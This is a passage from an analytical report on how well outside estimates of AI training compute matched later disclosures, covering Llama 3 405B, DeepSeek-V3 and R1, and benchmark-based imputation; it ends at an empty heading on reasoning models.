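Outsiders can recover earlier values from dated copies. DataHub, a site that hosts datasets, has a copy of the database dated 19 March 2026. Our World in Data keeps dated versions of its charts, including the 5 September 2025 version of *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025). Old versions of Epoch AI's own pages help too. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed Claude 3 among the models whose developers had not reported enough to estimate their compute. The 2025 list gives 1.6e25 FLOP for Claude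 3 Opus, inferred from benchmark scores, so that estimate must have appeared between the two versions.

The update date on a saved copy of a chart can be older than the chart's data. The September 2025 copy gives 12 March 2025 as its last update, but Our World in Data still showed that date on a related chart after retrieving new data in November 2026. The September copy therefore proves that an estimate was public by 5 September, but not that it was public in March. If a developer had disclosed its figure in June, this copy wouldn't show whether the estimate came before the disclosure. Saved copies also miss any estimate that Epoch AI added and then replaced between two of them.

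### Which models can be tested

Even a complete archive would cover an unrepresentative group of models. According to Epoch AI, only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the database have a training compute figure, and only those whose developers later published a figure can be used to test the estimates. Developers who publish their compute tend to publish other details too, such as model size and the amount of training data, which make the compute easier to estimate.

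Outsiders often have too little evidence to estimate the compute used by the most secretive developers. Eight of the 33 models on the 2025 list, all from OpenAI or Google, have no compute figure, only a judgement that they probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. According to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, OpenAI and Anthropic do not reveal which chips they used for which model, so even the peak speed in the hardware-time method is uncertain. A high success rate on models from Meta or DeepSeek could therefore overstate the accuracy of estimates for GPT or Claude models.

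Selection could also make the estimates look less accurate than they are. A developer might publish its compute because an outside estimate was badly wrong, and the cases available for testing would then include an unusual number of large errors. Closed developers have made so few disclosures that it is hard to know how often this happens. Counting calculation tests and inference tests separately reduces the problem, because good results on the many easy cases then don't offset poor results on the hard ones.

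## How close were the estimates for Llama 3 405B?

Llama 3 405B is a useful first case because Meta released information about it in stages. In early 2024, outsiders knew only about Meta's hardware. In April, they learned the model's approximate size and the probable amount of training data. In July, Meta published the training compute, 3.8e25 FLOP. The table compares that figure with what outsiders estimated, or could have estimated, at each stage.

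| Date | Evidence | Compute (FLOP) | Factor error | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | One cluster of 24,000 chips, running for 60 to 120 days | 4.9e25 to 9.8e25 | 1.3 to 2.6 | Reconstruction |
| April 2024 | 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6e25 | 1.06 | Reconstruction |
| June 2024 | SemiAnalysis chart | About 5e25 | 1.3 | Published estimate |
| July 2024 | Meta's chip-hours at 40% utilisation | 4.4e25 | 1.16 | Check after the disclosure |

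Only the June figure is an actual estimate made before the disclosure. The March and April figures are calculations from facts that were public at the time.

### Early 2024: hardware but no model size

In January 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company was training Llama 3 and would have 350,000 H100 chips. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Meta, the forward march of progress* (2024) repeated an estimate that the chips would cost about $20 billion. The summary it reproduced had no figure for the model's size or training data.

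On 12 March, Meta (2024) announced two clusters of about 24,000 H100s each and said that it used this design to train Llama 3. This was enough for a rough hardware-time estimate. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 24,000 H100s perform about 8.2e23 FLOP a day. Nobody outside Meta knew how long the run would last, but 60 to 120 days was a reasonable range for a large model. Multiplying the daily figure by those durations gives the range in the table.

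An outsider who assumed that Meta would train one model on both clusters would have estimated 9.8e25 to 2.0e26 FLOP, which is 2.6 to 5.2 times too high. Assuming that Meta would use all 350,000 chips, its company-wide target for the end of the year, would have made the estimate 19 to 38 times too high.

No outsider seems to have published an estimate of the model's compute in these months. Such an estimate would have been the hardest and most informative test in the Llama 3 case. The reconstruction can't replace it, because now that the answer is public, it is easy to assume one cluster rather than two, even though the March announcement gave no clear reason to.

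### April 2024: the size and a probable token count

On 18 April, Meta (2024) released the two smaller Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It said that it had trained both on up to 15 trillion tokens and that its largest models, with "over 400B parameters", were still training. Anyone could now count the operations:

6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6e25 FLOP

This estimate was 5% below the figure Meta published three months later. The calculation was already routine. On the day of the release, Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), an article in Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter, compared the compute of different models by multiplying their training tokens by their active parameters. It also reported that the large model would not be a mixture of experts, so all 400 billion parameters counted towards the compute.

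The token count was still an assumption. Meta had given it for the two finished models, and Interconnects noted that nobody had fully confirmed that the 400-billion-parameter model used the same dataset. The finished models gave some reason to doubt it because their data ended at different times, in March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter model and December 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

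Other assumptions about the amount of training data would have given worse estimates. Meta said in its announcement that the compute-optimal amount of data (the amount that gives the best model for a fixed compute budget) was about 200 billion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, or 25 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a 400-billion-parameter model would need 10 trillion tokens and 2.4e25 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 1.6. Meta had trained the 70-billion-parameter model on more than 200 tokens per parameter, and applying that ratio to the larger model would give about 2.1e26 FLOP, more than five times the actual figure. The estimate of 3.6e25 was accurate because Meta used about the same amount of data for all three models.

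The April announcement also improved the hardware evidence. Meta said that its best setup reached over 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip on 16,000 chips at once, and that useful training took up more than 95% of the time. These figures give about 5.3e23 FLOP a day, so only the number of training days was missing. If the largest model had been training since Zuckerberg's statement in January, it would have used 4.8e25 FLOP by the day of the announcement. But he might have been talking about the smaller models, and nobody outside Meta knew when the run would end. The hardware-time method therefore remained much less certain than operation counting.

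### June 2024: the SemiAnalysis chart

Patel and Nishball (2024) published SemiAnalysis's estimates in *100,000 H100 Clusters* on 17 June, five weeks before Meta's disclosure. They put GPT-4's training compute at about 2e25 FLOP, and in the text they wrote only that the compute for Llama 3 405B and two other models was "of similar magnitude or even higher". The chart at the top of the article plots a specific value for Llama 3 405B, which an analyst on an online forum later read as 5e25 FLOP. That reading gives a factor error of 1.3.

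Someone read that value off a chart, so it is approximate. If the reading is off by up to 20% in either direction, SemiAnalysis's estimate was off by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.6, which is still within a factor of two.

SemiAnalysis's estimate was less accurate than the simplest calculation. Patel and Nishball called the model "405B", so they knew its exact size. Multiplying 405 billion parameters by 6 and by 15 trillion tokens gives 3.6e25 FLOP, a factor error of 1.04. They may have worked from hardware instead. In the same article, they wrote that AI companies were reaching 40% utilisation on H100s with 16-bit numbers. At that rate, 16,384 chips would perform 5.0e25 FLOP in 90 days, which matches their estimate. However, the chart's caption gives its source only as "SemiAnalysis Estimates", and the match could be a coincidence.

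### July 2024: Meta's own figure

In its paper of 23 July, Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8e25 FLOP of pretraining compute. The standard rule gives 3.79e25 from the first two numbers, so Meta probably calculated its total in much the same way. Epoch AI lists the same 3.8e25, which it worked out from the parameters and the dataset size. Its entry is therefore a calculation test at most. (Epoch AI also inferred 2.6e25 for the model from benchmark scores, as a trial of that method.)

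Meta's own figure is slightly imprecise. In its paper, Meta calls 3.8e25 FLOP a "training budget", which it used to choose the model's size before training. Meta trained small models with up to 1e22 FLOP each and extrapolated from the results to find the best size for that budget, which was 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. By the standard rule, that training would take 4.0e25 FLOP, or 5% more than the budget.

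The total also depends on whether it includes attention. NVIDIA puts the compute for one 8,192-token sequence at 2.17e16 FLOP, about 9% more than the standard rule gives, or 4.1e25 for 15.6 trillion tokens. Its allowance for attention is about twice the 4% that the usual attention formula gives for this model, probably because it counts comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't use. Measured against 4.1e25, the April calculation's factor error rises from 1.06 to 1.15, while SemiAnalysis's falls to 1.2. Differences of less than about 10% therefore reflect counting conventions more than the estimator's skill.

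### Checking the figure against chip-hours

Meta also published how long its chips ran. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a page for a repackaged copy of the model, reproduces Meta's figure of 30.84 million H100-hours. The hardware-time method then gives:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989e12 FLOP per second × 0.4 = 4.4e25 FLOP

This estimate is 1.16 times Meta's total. The usual utilisation range of 30% to 50% gives 3.3e25 to 5.5e25, which contains Meta's figure. Downtime can explain most of the remaining difference. Meta measured utilisation of 38% to 43% in different phases of the run, but wrote that useful training took up only a little over 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the interruptions, multiplying by 0.9 reduces the estimate to 4.0e25. In its April announcement, Meta had put useful training at over 95%, which would give 4.2e25.

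The two methods are not fully independent, because Meta's utilisation figure already depends on a count of operations per token. Developers can't read utilisation directly off a chip, so they calculate it. According to NVIDIA's instructions, they work out how many operations each batch of text should take, then divide by the time it took, the number of chips and their peak speed. The agreement between the two methods is good evidence that Meta processed about 15.6 trillion tokens in the hours it reported, but it doesn't independently confirm the number of operations per token.

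Meta's figures for training time are also easy to misuse. Its total of 39.3 million chip-hours covers all three Llama 3.1 models, and applying it to the largest one alone would give 5.6e25 FLOP, too high by a factor of almost 1.5. The paper describes 466 interruptions to training over a 54-day period, but this was only part of the run. The largest model's 30.84 million chip-hours correspond to about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Treating 54 days as the full duration would give 3.0e25 FLOP, too low by a factor of 1.3.

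The same check works much less well for the two smaller models. Meta also published their chip-hours and reported training each on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Chip-hours | Compute at 40% utilisation | Compute by operation counting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 2.1e24 | 7.2e23 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 1.0e25 | 6.3e24 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 4.4e25 | 3.8e25 | 1.16 |

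The chip-hours for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, match its operation count only if the chips averaged 14% of their peak speed. Meta's paper gives utilisation only for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the reason for the low figure is unclear. The chips may have run inefficiently, or the hours may include work other than the main training run. An outsider working only from Meta's exact chip-hours would still have overestimated the smallest model's compute by nearly a factor of 3, the limit of the range for Epoch AI's Confident label.

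### Why the April estimate was easy

By April 2024, Meta had published enough that estimating the training compute of its largest model was close to simple arithmetic. The true size was 1% above 400 billion parameters and the true token count was 4% above 15 trillion, so an estimate using those round figures could hardly be far off. The only real judgement was that Meta would train the large model on about as much text as the smaller ones. The small error is therefore weak evidence of how accurate estimates are for models whose developers publish neither number.

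Outsiders who study closed models usually have information more like what was public about Llama 3 405B in March 2024, when they would have had to guess both the length of the run and how much of the cluster Meta would use. Meta trained the model on at most 16,384 of the cluster's 24,000 chips. An outsider who knew the run took 78 days, but assumed that Meta used the whole cluster at 40% utilisation, would still have overestimated the compute by a factor of 1.7.

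## How close were the estimates for DeepSeek-V3 and R1?

DeepSeek published figures for its V3 model in December 2024, and outsiders then tried to work out whether to believe them. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Outsiders estimated the cost of R1's reinforcement learning that month, and DeepSeek didn't publish its own figure until September, so only R1 tests an estimate made before the disclosure.

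### Checking the figures for V3

After R1 came out, many people suspected that DeepSeek had understated what V3 cost to train. One reason, according to Epoch AI, was that V3 seemed too good for its compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much and did significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch AI attributed the difference to better methods, and checked the figures by counting operations:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3e24 FLOP

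Epoch AI rounded its estimate for DeepSeek-V3 to 3e24 FLOP. DeepSeek had reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Epoch AI assumed a peak speed of 1.5e15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which implies that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak. That is below the usual 30% to 50%, so the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for the amount of work. If DeepSeek had reported only a small part of the hours it used, the calculated utilisation would have been implausibly high.

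Epoch AI attributed the low utilisation to the need to move data between chips. In most of V3's layers, each token goes to 8 of 256 small networks called experts, which are mostly on different chips. Sending the tokens to their experts would alone have taken about 11 days over the links between machines. With the return trips and the backward pass, the total could have exceeded the 55 days the whole run lasted. DeepSeek avoided this by calculating while data was in transit and by steering tokens towards experts that were close together.

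DeepSeek released the model, so anyone could confirm its size, and Epoch AI accounted for 653 billion of the 671 billion parameters from a configuration file. The token count and the chip-hours came only from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had understated both by the same factor, the check would still have given a utilisation of 23%. Epoch AI could say only that 14.8 trillion tokens was in line with other models of this scale. The check showed that the figures were consistent with each other and physically plausible, which was enough to rebut the claim that they couldn't be right.

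### DeepSeek's later measurements

In May 2025, DeepSeek published *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which put the training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7e24 FLOP for all 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard rule's estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 1.13.

Attention accounts for nearly all of this difference. Zhao and colleagues reported that each chip ran at 385 trillion FLOP per second if attention counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, or 432 trillion if it counts comparisons in both directions. The model uses only the comparisons with earlier tokens, which are half of the total, so they must account for as much as the unused half, or 47 trillion. That is 12% of 385 trillion, or about 30 billion of the 250 billion FLOP per token. The remaining 220 billion is almost exactly 6 times the number of active parameters. For Llama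 3 405B, the same comparison gives a total less than 1% above the standard rule.

The measurements also showed that Epoch AI had assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek used. Zhao and colleagues reported that 385 trillion FLOP per second was 38.9% of the chips' 16-bit peak, which puts that peak at 989 trillion, the same as an H100's. The true 8-bit peak was about 2.0e15 FLOP per second, so the utilisation was 19.5% rather than 23%. Epoch AI's figure was close partly because underestimating the operations lowered the calculated utilisation, while underestimating the peak speed raised it.

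A hardware-time estimate depends on the assumed number format. At 40% utilisation, DeepSeek's chip-hours give 3.8e24 FLOP if we use the chips' 16-bit peak speed, which is within 3% of DeepSeek's own figure, but 7.6e24 FLOP if we use the 8-bit peak.

Zhao and colleagues also reported that V3 processed about 273 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days and 2.67 million chip-hours, which matches the original report. Although the daily figure also comes from DeepSeek, it is slightly better evidence than a restatement would be, because they published it to compare two network designs, not to defend the cost of V3.

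### One training run or the whole company?

Much of the public argument about V3 was about DeepSeek's total spending rather than the compute used to train the model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to passing off one item on a bill of materials as the price of the product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. They estimated total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million in operating costs.

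The $1.6 billion is almost 290 times what DeepSeek reported for V3, but that ratio isn't a factor error. The larger figure covers servers that the two companies also used for research, trading and serving customers, so both figures can be true. V3 was trained on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the 10,000 H800s that Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had. They attributed the $6 million to the chip cost of the pretraining run and gave no competing estimate for that run.

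Others added to the confusion by attributing V3's cost to R1. In Fortune (2025), the investor Gavin Baker called a $6 million cost for R1 wildly misleading because it left out research and experiments. But the $6 million was the cost of V3, and in January 2025 DeepSeek hadn't published a figure for R1's training.

Patel and colleagues made one claim about a specific training run, suggesting that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the paper because the amount would show that the company had more chips than it admitted.

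### Estimating R1's reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the V3 base model. At each step, the model wrote several answers to each question in a batch, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average for that question.

To estimate the compute, Epoch AI multiplied the number of steps, questions per step, answers per question and tokens per answer, then converted the tokens into FLOP:

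8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 = 6.2e23 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated 6.1e23 FLOP. It took the number of steps and the average answer length from charts in DeepSeek's January paper. The paper didn't state the number of questions or answers per step, so Epoch AI used the values from DeepSeek's earlier work.

The 8 replaces the 6 in the standard rule because V3's attention requires an unusual amount of compute. Epoch AI estimated that attention would double the forward pass from 2 FLOP to 4 for answers of about 4,000 tokens, and left the backward pass at 4.

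To get a cost, Epoch AI assumed that the chips performed as many operations per second as they had in V3's pretraining. At $2 per chip-hour, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero came to around $1 million. Epoch AI made two further checks:

- The run would generate about 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek charged customers $1.10 per million tokens for V3, or $0.30 with a temporary discount, so generating the text should have cost at most $2.2 million and perhaps $600,000.
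- Writing 8,000 answers of 4,000 tokens one after another, at the 50 tokens per second that customers got from R1, would take seven to eight days. This was short enough to be practical.

To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base model, fine-tuned it on examples that came partly from R1-Zero, and ran another phase of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI thought this phase might have cost as much as the first, but it kept $1 million as its estimate for everything after V3 because the batch size it had assumed might be too high. It thought this figure was about as likely to be too low as too high.

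Epoch AI warned that batch size was the largest source of uncertainty. For example, it said that if DeepSeek used 512 questions per step instead of 1,024, all of Epoch's cost estimates would be too high by a factor of 2.

### The September 2025 disclosure

DeepSeek published the cost of R1 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that this was the first time the figure had been public. The supplement divides it as follows:

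| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Epoch AI estimated that training R1 from V3 cost $1 million, 3.4 times the figure disclosed eight months later. The comparison is fair because the estimate came before the disclosure and both figures cover only chip time for that training, without experiments or salaries. Both also use $2 per chip-hour, so the error is entirely in the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI had to infer that number, but this was easier than for most closed models because DeepSeek had published R1's size, its training method and charts of its progress.

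The error for R1-Zero alone was larger, almost a factor of 5. The total was closer because Epoch AI added nothing for the later stages, which made up about a third of the actual cost. If Epoch AI had doubled its estimate to allow for the second phase, the estimate would have been too high by a factor of almost 7.

Epoch AI's estimate of the duration was much closer. R1-Zero took about 198 hours, or just over eight days, compared with the seven to eight days Epoch AI had calculated. But DeepSeek used only 512 chips, while Epoch AI had considered a cluster of 2,048, the size used for V3.

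The use of 512 chips also counts against SemiAnalysis's suspicion about R1. DeepSeek had already acknowledged using four times as many for V3, so disclosing the number would not have exposed a hidden stockpile. Someone who distrusts DeepSeek could still doubt the new figures, which also exclude preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

### Errors that cancelled

The disclosed chip-hours show that the FLOP estimate was further off than the dollar estimate, which was wrong by a factor of 3.4. At the peak speed that Epoch AI had assumed, 512 chips running for 198 hours could perform at most 5.5e23 FLOP, less than its estimate of 6.1e23. Even at the true 8-bit peak, reaching 6.1e23 would require 84% utilisation, far above what V3 achieved in pretraining. At their pretraining speed, the chips would have performed 1.4e23 FLOP, so the estimate was too high by a factor of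 at least 4.3 unless reinforcement learning somehow ran faster.

It almost certainly ran slower, because a model generates its answers one token at a time, which chips do inefficiently. How much slower depends on the batch size. The supplement gives the settings for R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, a smaller model that DeepSeek trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning. The supplement's charts for the full-size R1-Zero extend to about 10,000 steps.

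| Input | Epoch AI's assumption | DeepSeek's supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | About 10,000 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 (smaller model) |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 (smaller model) |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 (smaller model) |

If the full-size model used the same batch, and its answers averaged the 4,000 tokens that Epoch AI assumed, Epoch AI's formula gives:

10,000 × 32 × 16 × 4,000 × 37 billion × 8 = 6.1e21 FLOP

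This is a hundredth of the original estimate. Dividing it by the disclosed chip-hours gives a speed of only about 17 trillion FLOP per second per chip, while Epoch AI had assumed about 350 trillion. If this figure is right, Epoch AI overestimated the operations by a factor of 100 and the speed by a factor of 21. Because cost is proportional to operations divided by speed, the two errors mostly cancelled, and the cost estimate for R1-Zero was too high by a factor of almost 5.

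The disclosed time is consistent with the smaller batch. R1-Zero's 10,000 steps took 198 hours, an average of 71 seconds each. The smaller model generated 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 steps. If R1-Zero did the same, it would have had 19 minutes for each round. The smaller model's answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, and an answer of that length takes 11 minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second. Chips that finish shorter answers may have to wait for the longest ones, which would help explain the low speed.

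Two other inputs could make the true compute higher than 6.1e21 FLOP. R1-Zero's answers grew to about 8,000 tokens by the end of training, so the average could have been above 4,000. The 8 FLOP per parameter also looks too low. DeepSeek's software unloads the model after generating the answers and reloads it for training, which requires a new forward pass, whereas Epoch AI assumed that training could reuse the one from generation. The software also runs each answer through a reference copy of the model. These two passes raise the figure to about 12. With that change and an average of 8,000 tokens, the total is 1.8e22 FLOP and the overestimate falls to a factor of 34. The speed error falls to a factor of 7, so the cost error stays the same.

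Epoch AI therefore correctly identified the input most likely to be wrong, but its example of a factor of 2 understated the possible error. With 512 questions and 64 answers each, the formula still gives 3.1e23 FLOP, more than twice what the chips could have done at V3's pretraining speed. On the smaller model's settings, the number of answers per step was off by a factor of 128.

### Measuring reinforcement learning by time or by FLOP

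Epoch AI has since changed its assumption about speed. In January 2025, it argued that reinforcement learning would take as much chip time as V3's pretraining only if utilisation fell to about 5%, and it called such low figures unrealistic. By March 2026, Denain and Wu assumed 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their analysis and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The two recalculations for R1-Zero correspond to about 2% and 5% of the 16-bit peak, so they fit the appendix's range better. Changing only the speed assumption would have made the January estimate worse. At 5% of the 16-bit peak, 6.1e23 FLOP would have cost about $6.9 million, 34 times the disclosed cost of R1-Zero.

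The low speed also affects how large reinforcement learning appears relative to pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts R1's post-training at about 5% of the overall total. Both figures are shares of chip-hours. In FLOP, the recalculated range for R1-Zero is 0.2% to 0.5% of V3's pretraining, while Epoch AI's January estimate implied almost a fifth. An outsider who used the chip-hour share to estimate the FLOP of reinforcement learning would overstate it by a factor of roughly 10 to 20, although R1-Zero's total would still be off by less than 4%.

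As reinforcement learning takes up more of the total compute in later models, a wrong guess about batch size or speed will have a larger effect on the estimate for the whole model. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes a single research run of 100,000 chip-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, but on Nvidia's newer and faster GB200 chips. The whole study took more than 400,000 chip-hours.

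## How well does inferring compute from benchmark scores work?

For many closed models, outsiders lack the kind of detail DeepSeek published about R1, but they can still see the models' benchmark scores. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, so Epoch AI has used these scores to estimate the compute of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, a method called benchmark imputation.

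### From scores to compute

Epoch AI starts with models whose training compute is known and collects their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests such as MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (difficult science questions). For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, of score against the logarithm of compute. The curve is flat at the bottom, where the test is too hard for small models, and flat again at the top, where large models get almost everything right. Ignoring points won by guessing, the simplest version is:

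score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (log₁₀ C − m)))

Here C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀ C at which models score 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. To estimate the compute of an unknown model, the outsider puts in its score and solves for C:

log₁₀ C = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ a

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measured the slope for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using 809 models. The result corresponds to a = 0.79. If models trained with 1e25 FLOP score 50%, the estimate for a model that scores 60% would therefore be 3.3e25 FLOP.

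Epoch AI repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median, so one unusual score has little effect. This helps with models that have particular strengths. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) found that several Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. But if a model scores unusually well for its compute on every benchmark, every estimate will be too high, and so will the median.

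To limit this problem, Epoch AI used only reference models at least as efficient as Llama 3. It first fitted a curve to the Llama 3 models, then kept other models only if they scored higher than the curve predicted for their compute. The closed models whose compute it wanted to estimate were probably also more efficient than Llama 3. Including older, less efficient models would have raised the compute that the curve predicted for each score, making the estimates for the closed models too high.

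The compute of the reference models is sometimes uncertain too. Epoch AI cites Mistral Large as a model with known compute, but it based its own figure for that model on a remark about cost.

### The leave-one-out test

Epoch AI tested the method by removing a model from the data, refitting the curves to the rest, and estimating the removed model's compute from its scores. The table shows every result Epoch AI listed, with the factor errors added.

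| Removed from the fit | Model estimated | True compute | Estimate | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 (too high) |
| Qwen-2 | Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 (too high) |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 (too high) |
| Llama 3 405B | Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 (too low) |
| Llama 3 family | Llama 3 8B | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 (too low) |
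| Llama 3 family | Llama 3 70B | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 (too high) |
| Llama 3 family | Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 (too high) |

Epoch AI did not name the models in the last three rows, but their true compute identifies them. Four of the seven estimates are within a factor of 2 of the true compute, five are within a factor of 3 and all seven are within a factor of 10. Two of the estimates are for Llama 3 405B, both within a factor of 2. If each model is counted once, three of the six are within a factor of 2, four are within a factor of 3 and all six are within a factor of 10.

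Epoch AI reports that the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The seven errors in the table also average 2.2 and range from 1.1 to 4.6, so the interval seems to describe the spread of individual errors rather than uncertainty about the mean.

The scores clearly provide some information about compute. If someone ignored them and guessed that each of the six models had used the geometric mean of the other five models' compute, the mean error would be a factor of 5.6, and the guess for Llama 3 405B would be 15 times too low.

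The estimates depend heavily on which other models are in the fit. When Epoch AI left out only Llama 3 405B, its estimate was 2.6e25 FLOP. When Epoch AI also left out the two smaller Llama models, the estimate rose to 4.6e25 FLOP, even though the 405B model's benchmark scores were the same. The estimated gaps between the Llama models were also wrong. The 70B model took about 9 times as much compute as the 8B model, but their estimates differed by a factor of 57. The 405B model took 6 times as much compute as the 70B model, but its estimate was only 2.3 times as high.

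### How far the test applies to closed models

The test covers only six models from three developers, all open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). Only one of them, Llama 3 405B, took more than 1e25 FLOP to train, but Epoch AI used the method mainly to look for closed models above that level.

The people who designed the method also tested it, and they already knew the answers. Removing a model keeps it from influencing the curve, but it could still have influenced earlier choices, such as which benchmarks to include.

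Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5 suggest that the errors for closed models could be larger. Inferring compute from benchmark scores gave 6.4e25 FLOP, but even Epoch AI's lowest estimates of the hardware and training time, 40,000 H100s for 90 days, imply about 1.2e26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Both figures are outside estimates, so either could be wrong.

### Models with the same score can differ in compute

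Imputation estimates how much compute a typical reference model would need to match the unknown model's scores. This equals the unknown model's actual compute only if the two models are equally efficient. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) calculated a similar quantity, the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match each model's ability. They used it to measure ability, not to estimate how much compute the developer had used. Within each model family, ability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, but some families got much more ability than others from the same compute.

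Mertens and colleagues found that, even after they adjusted for developer and release period, models at the 10th percentile of efficiency needed 41 times as much compute as models at the 90th to get the same MMLU-Pro score. On a mathematics benchmark, the gap was a factor of 186. If the MMLU-Pro differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate from one MMLU-Pro score would typically be off by a factor of 2.7, and 90% of estimates would be within a factor of about 11. That 90% range is close to the range for Epoch AI's "Likely" label.

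Imputation should do better than this because it combines several benchmarks and leaves out inefficient reference models. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, which makes scores more informative for the largest models. But their adjustment requires each developer's average efficiency, which outsiders can't measure if the developer doesn't disclose its compute.

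Small differences in score also lead to large differences in estimated compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 1e24 FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute raises the score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, by about 12 percentage points. At that rate, doubling compute raises the score by less than 4 points, and tripling it by less than 6. Ho and colleagues warn that scores often depend heavily on how the tester words the questions and how much computation the model is allowed to use to answer them.

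A small difference in score changes the compute estimate even more near the top of the curve. With the MMLU-Pro slope, raising a score from 50% to 55% multiplies the estimate by 1.8, but raising it from 90% to 95% multiplies it by almost 9. A benchmark on which the best models score close to 100% is therefore of little use for estimating their compute.

### Newer models look larger than they are

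Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, through better algorithms and better training data. If the unknown model is newer than the reference models, imputation mistakes some of this progress for extra compute. The size of the error depends on the rate of progress, which is itself very uncertain:

- Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, but their results range from no change to a fiftyfold fall.
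- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute.

The next table shows how much too high an estimate would be at some of these rates if the unknown model were otherwise typical.

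| Annual fall in compute needed | 3 months newer | 6 months newer | 12 months newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 16× | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |

At the middle rate, a six-month gap is enough to put an estimate off by more than a factor of 3. This is why Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from benchmark scores, as Google released it later than the other models Epoch AI had estimated this way.

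Researchers also can't use imputed values to study how scores depend on compute. Suppose a model took 1e25 FLOP but scored as well as a typical reference model with 4e25. Imputation would record 4e25, making the model look no more efficient than the reference models when it was four times as efficient. Many such values would make the relationship between compute and scores look stronger than it is and hide algorithmic progress. Epoch AI tells researchers to exclude these entries from such studies.

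### Why the method fails for reasoning models

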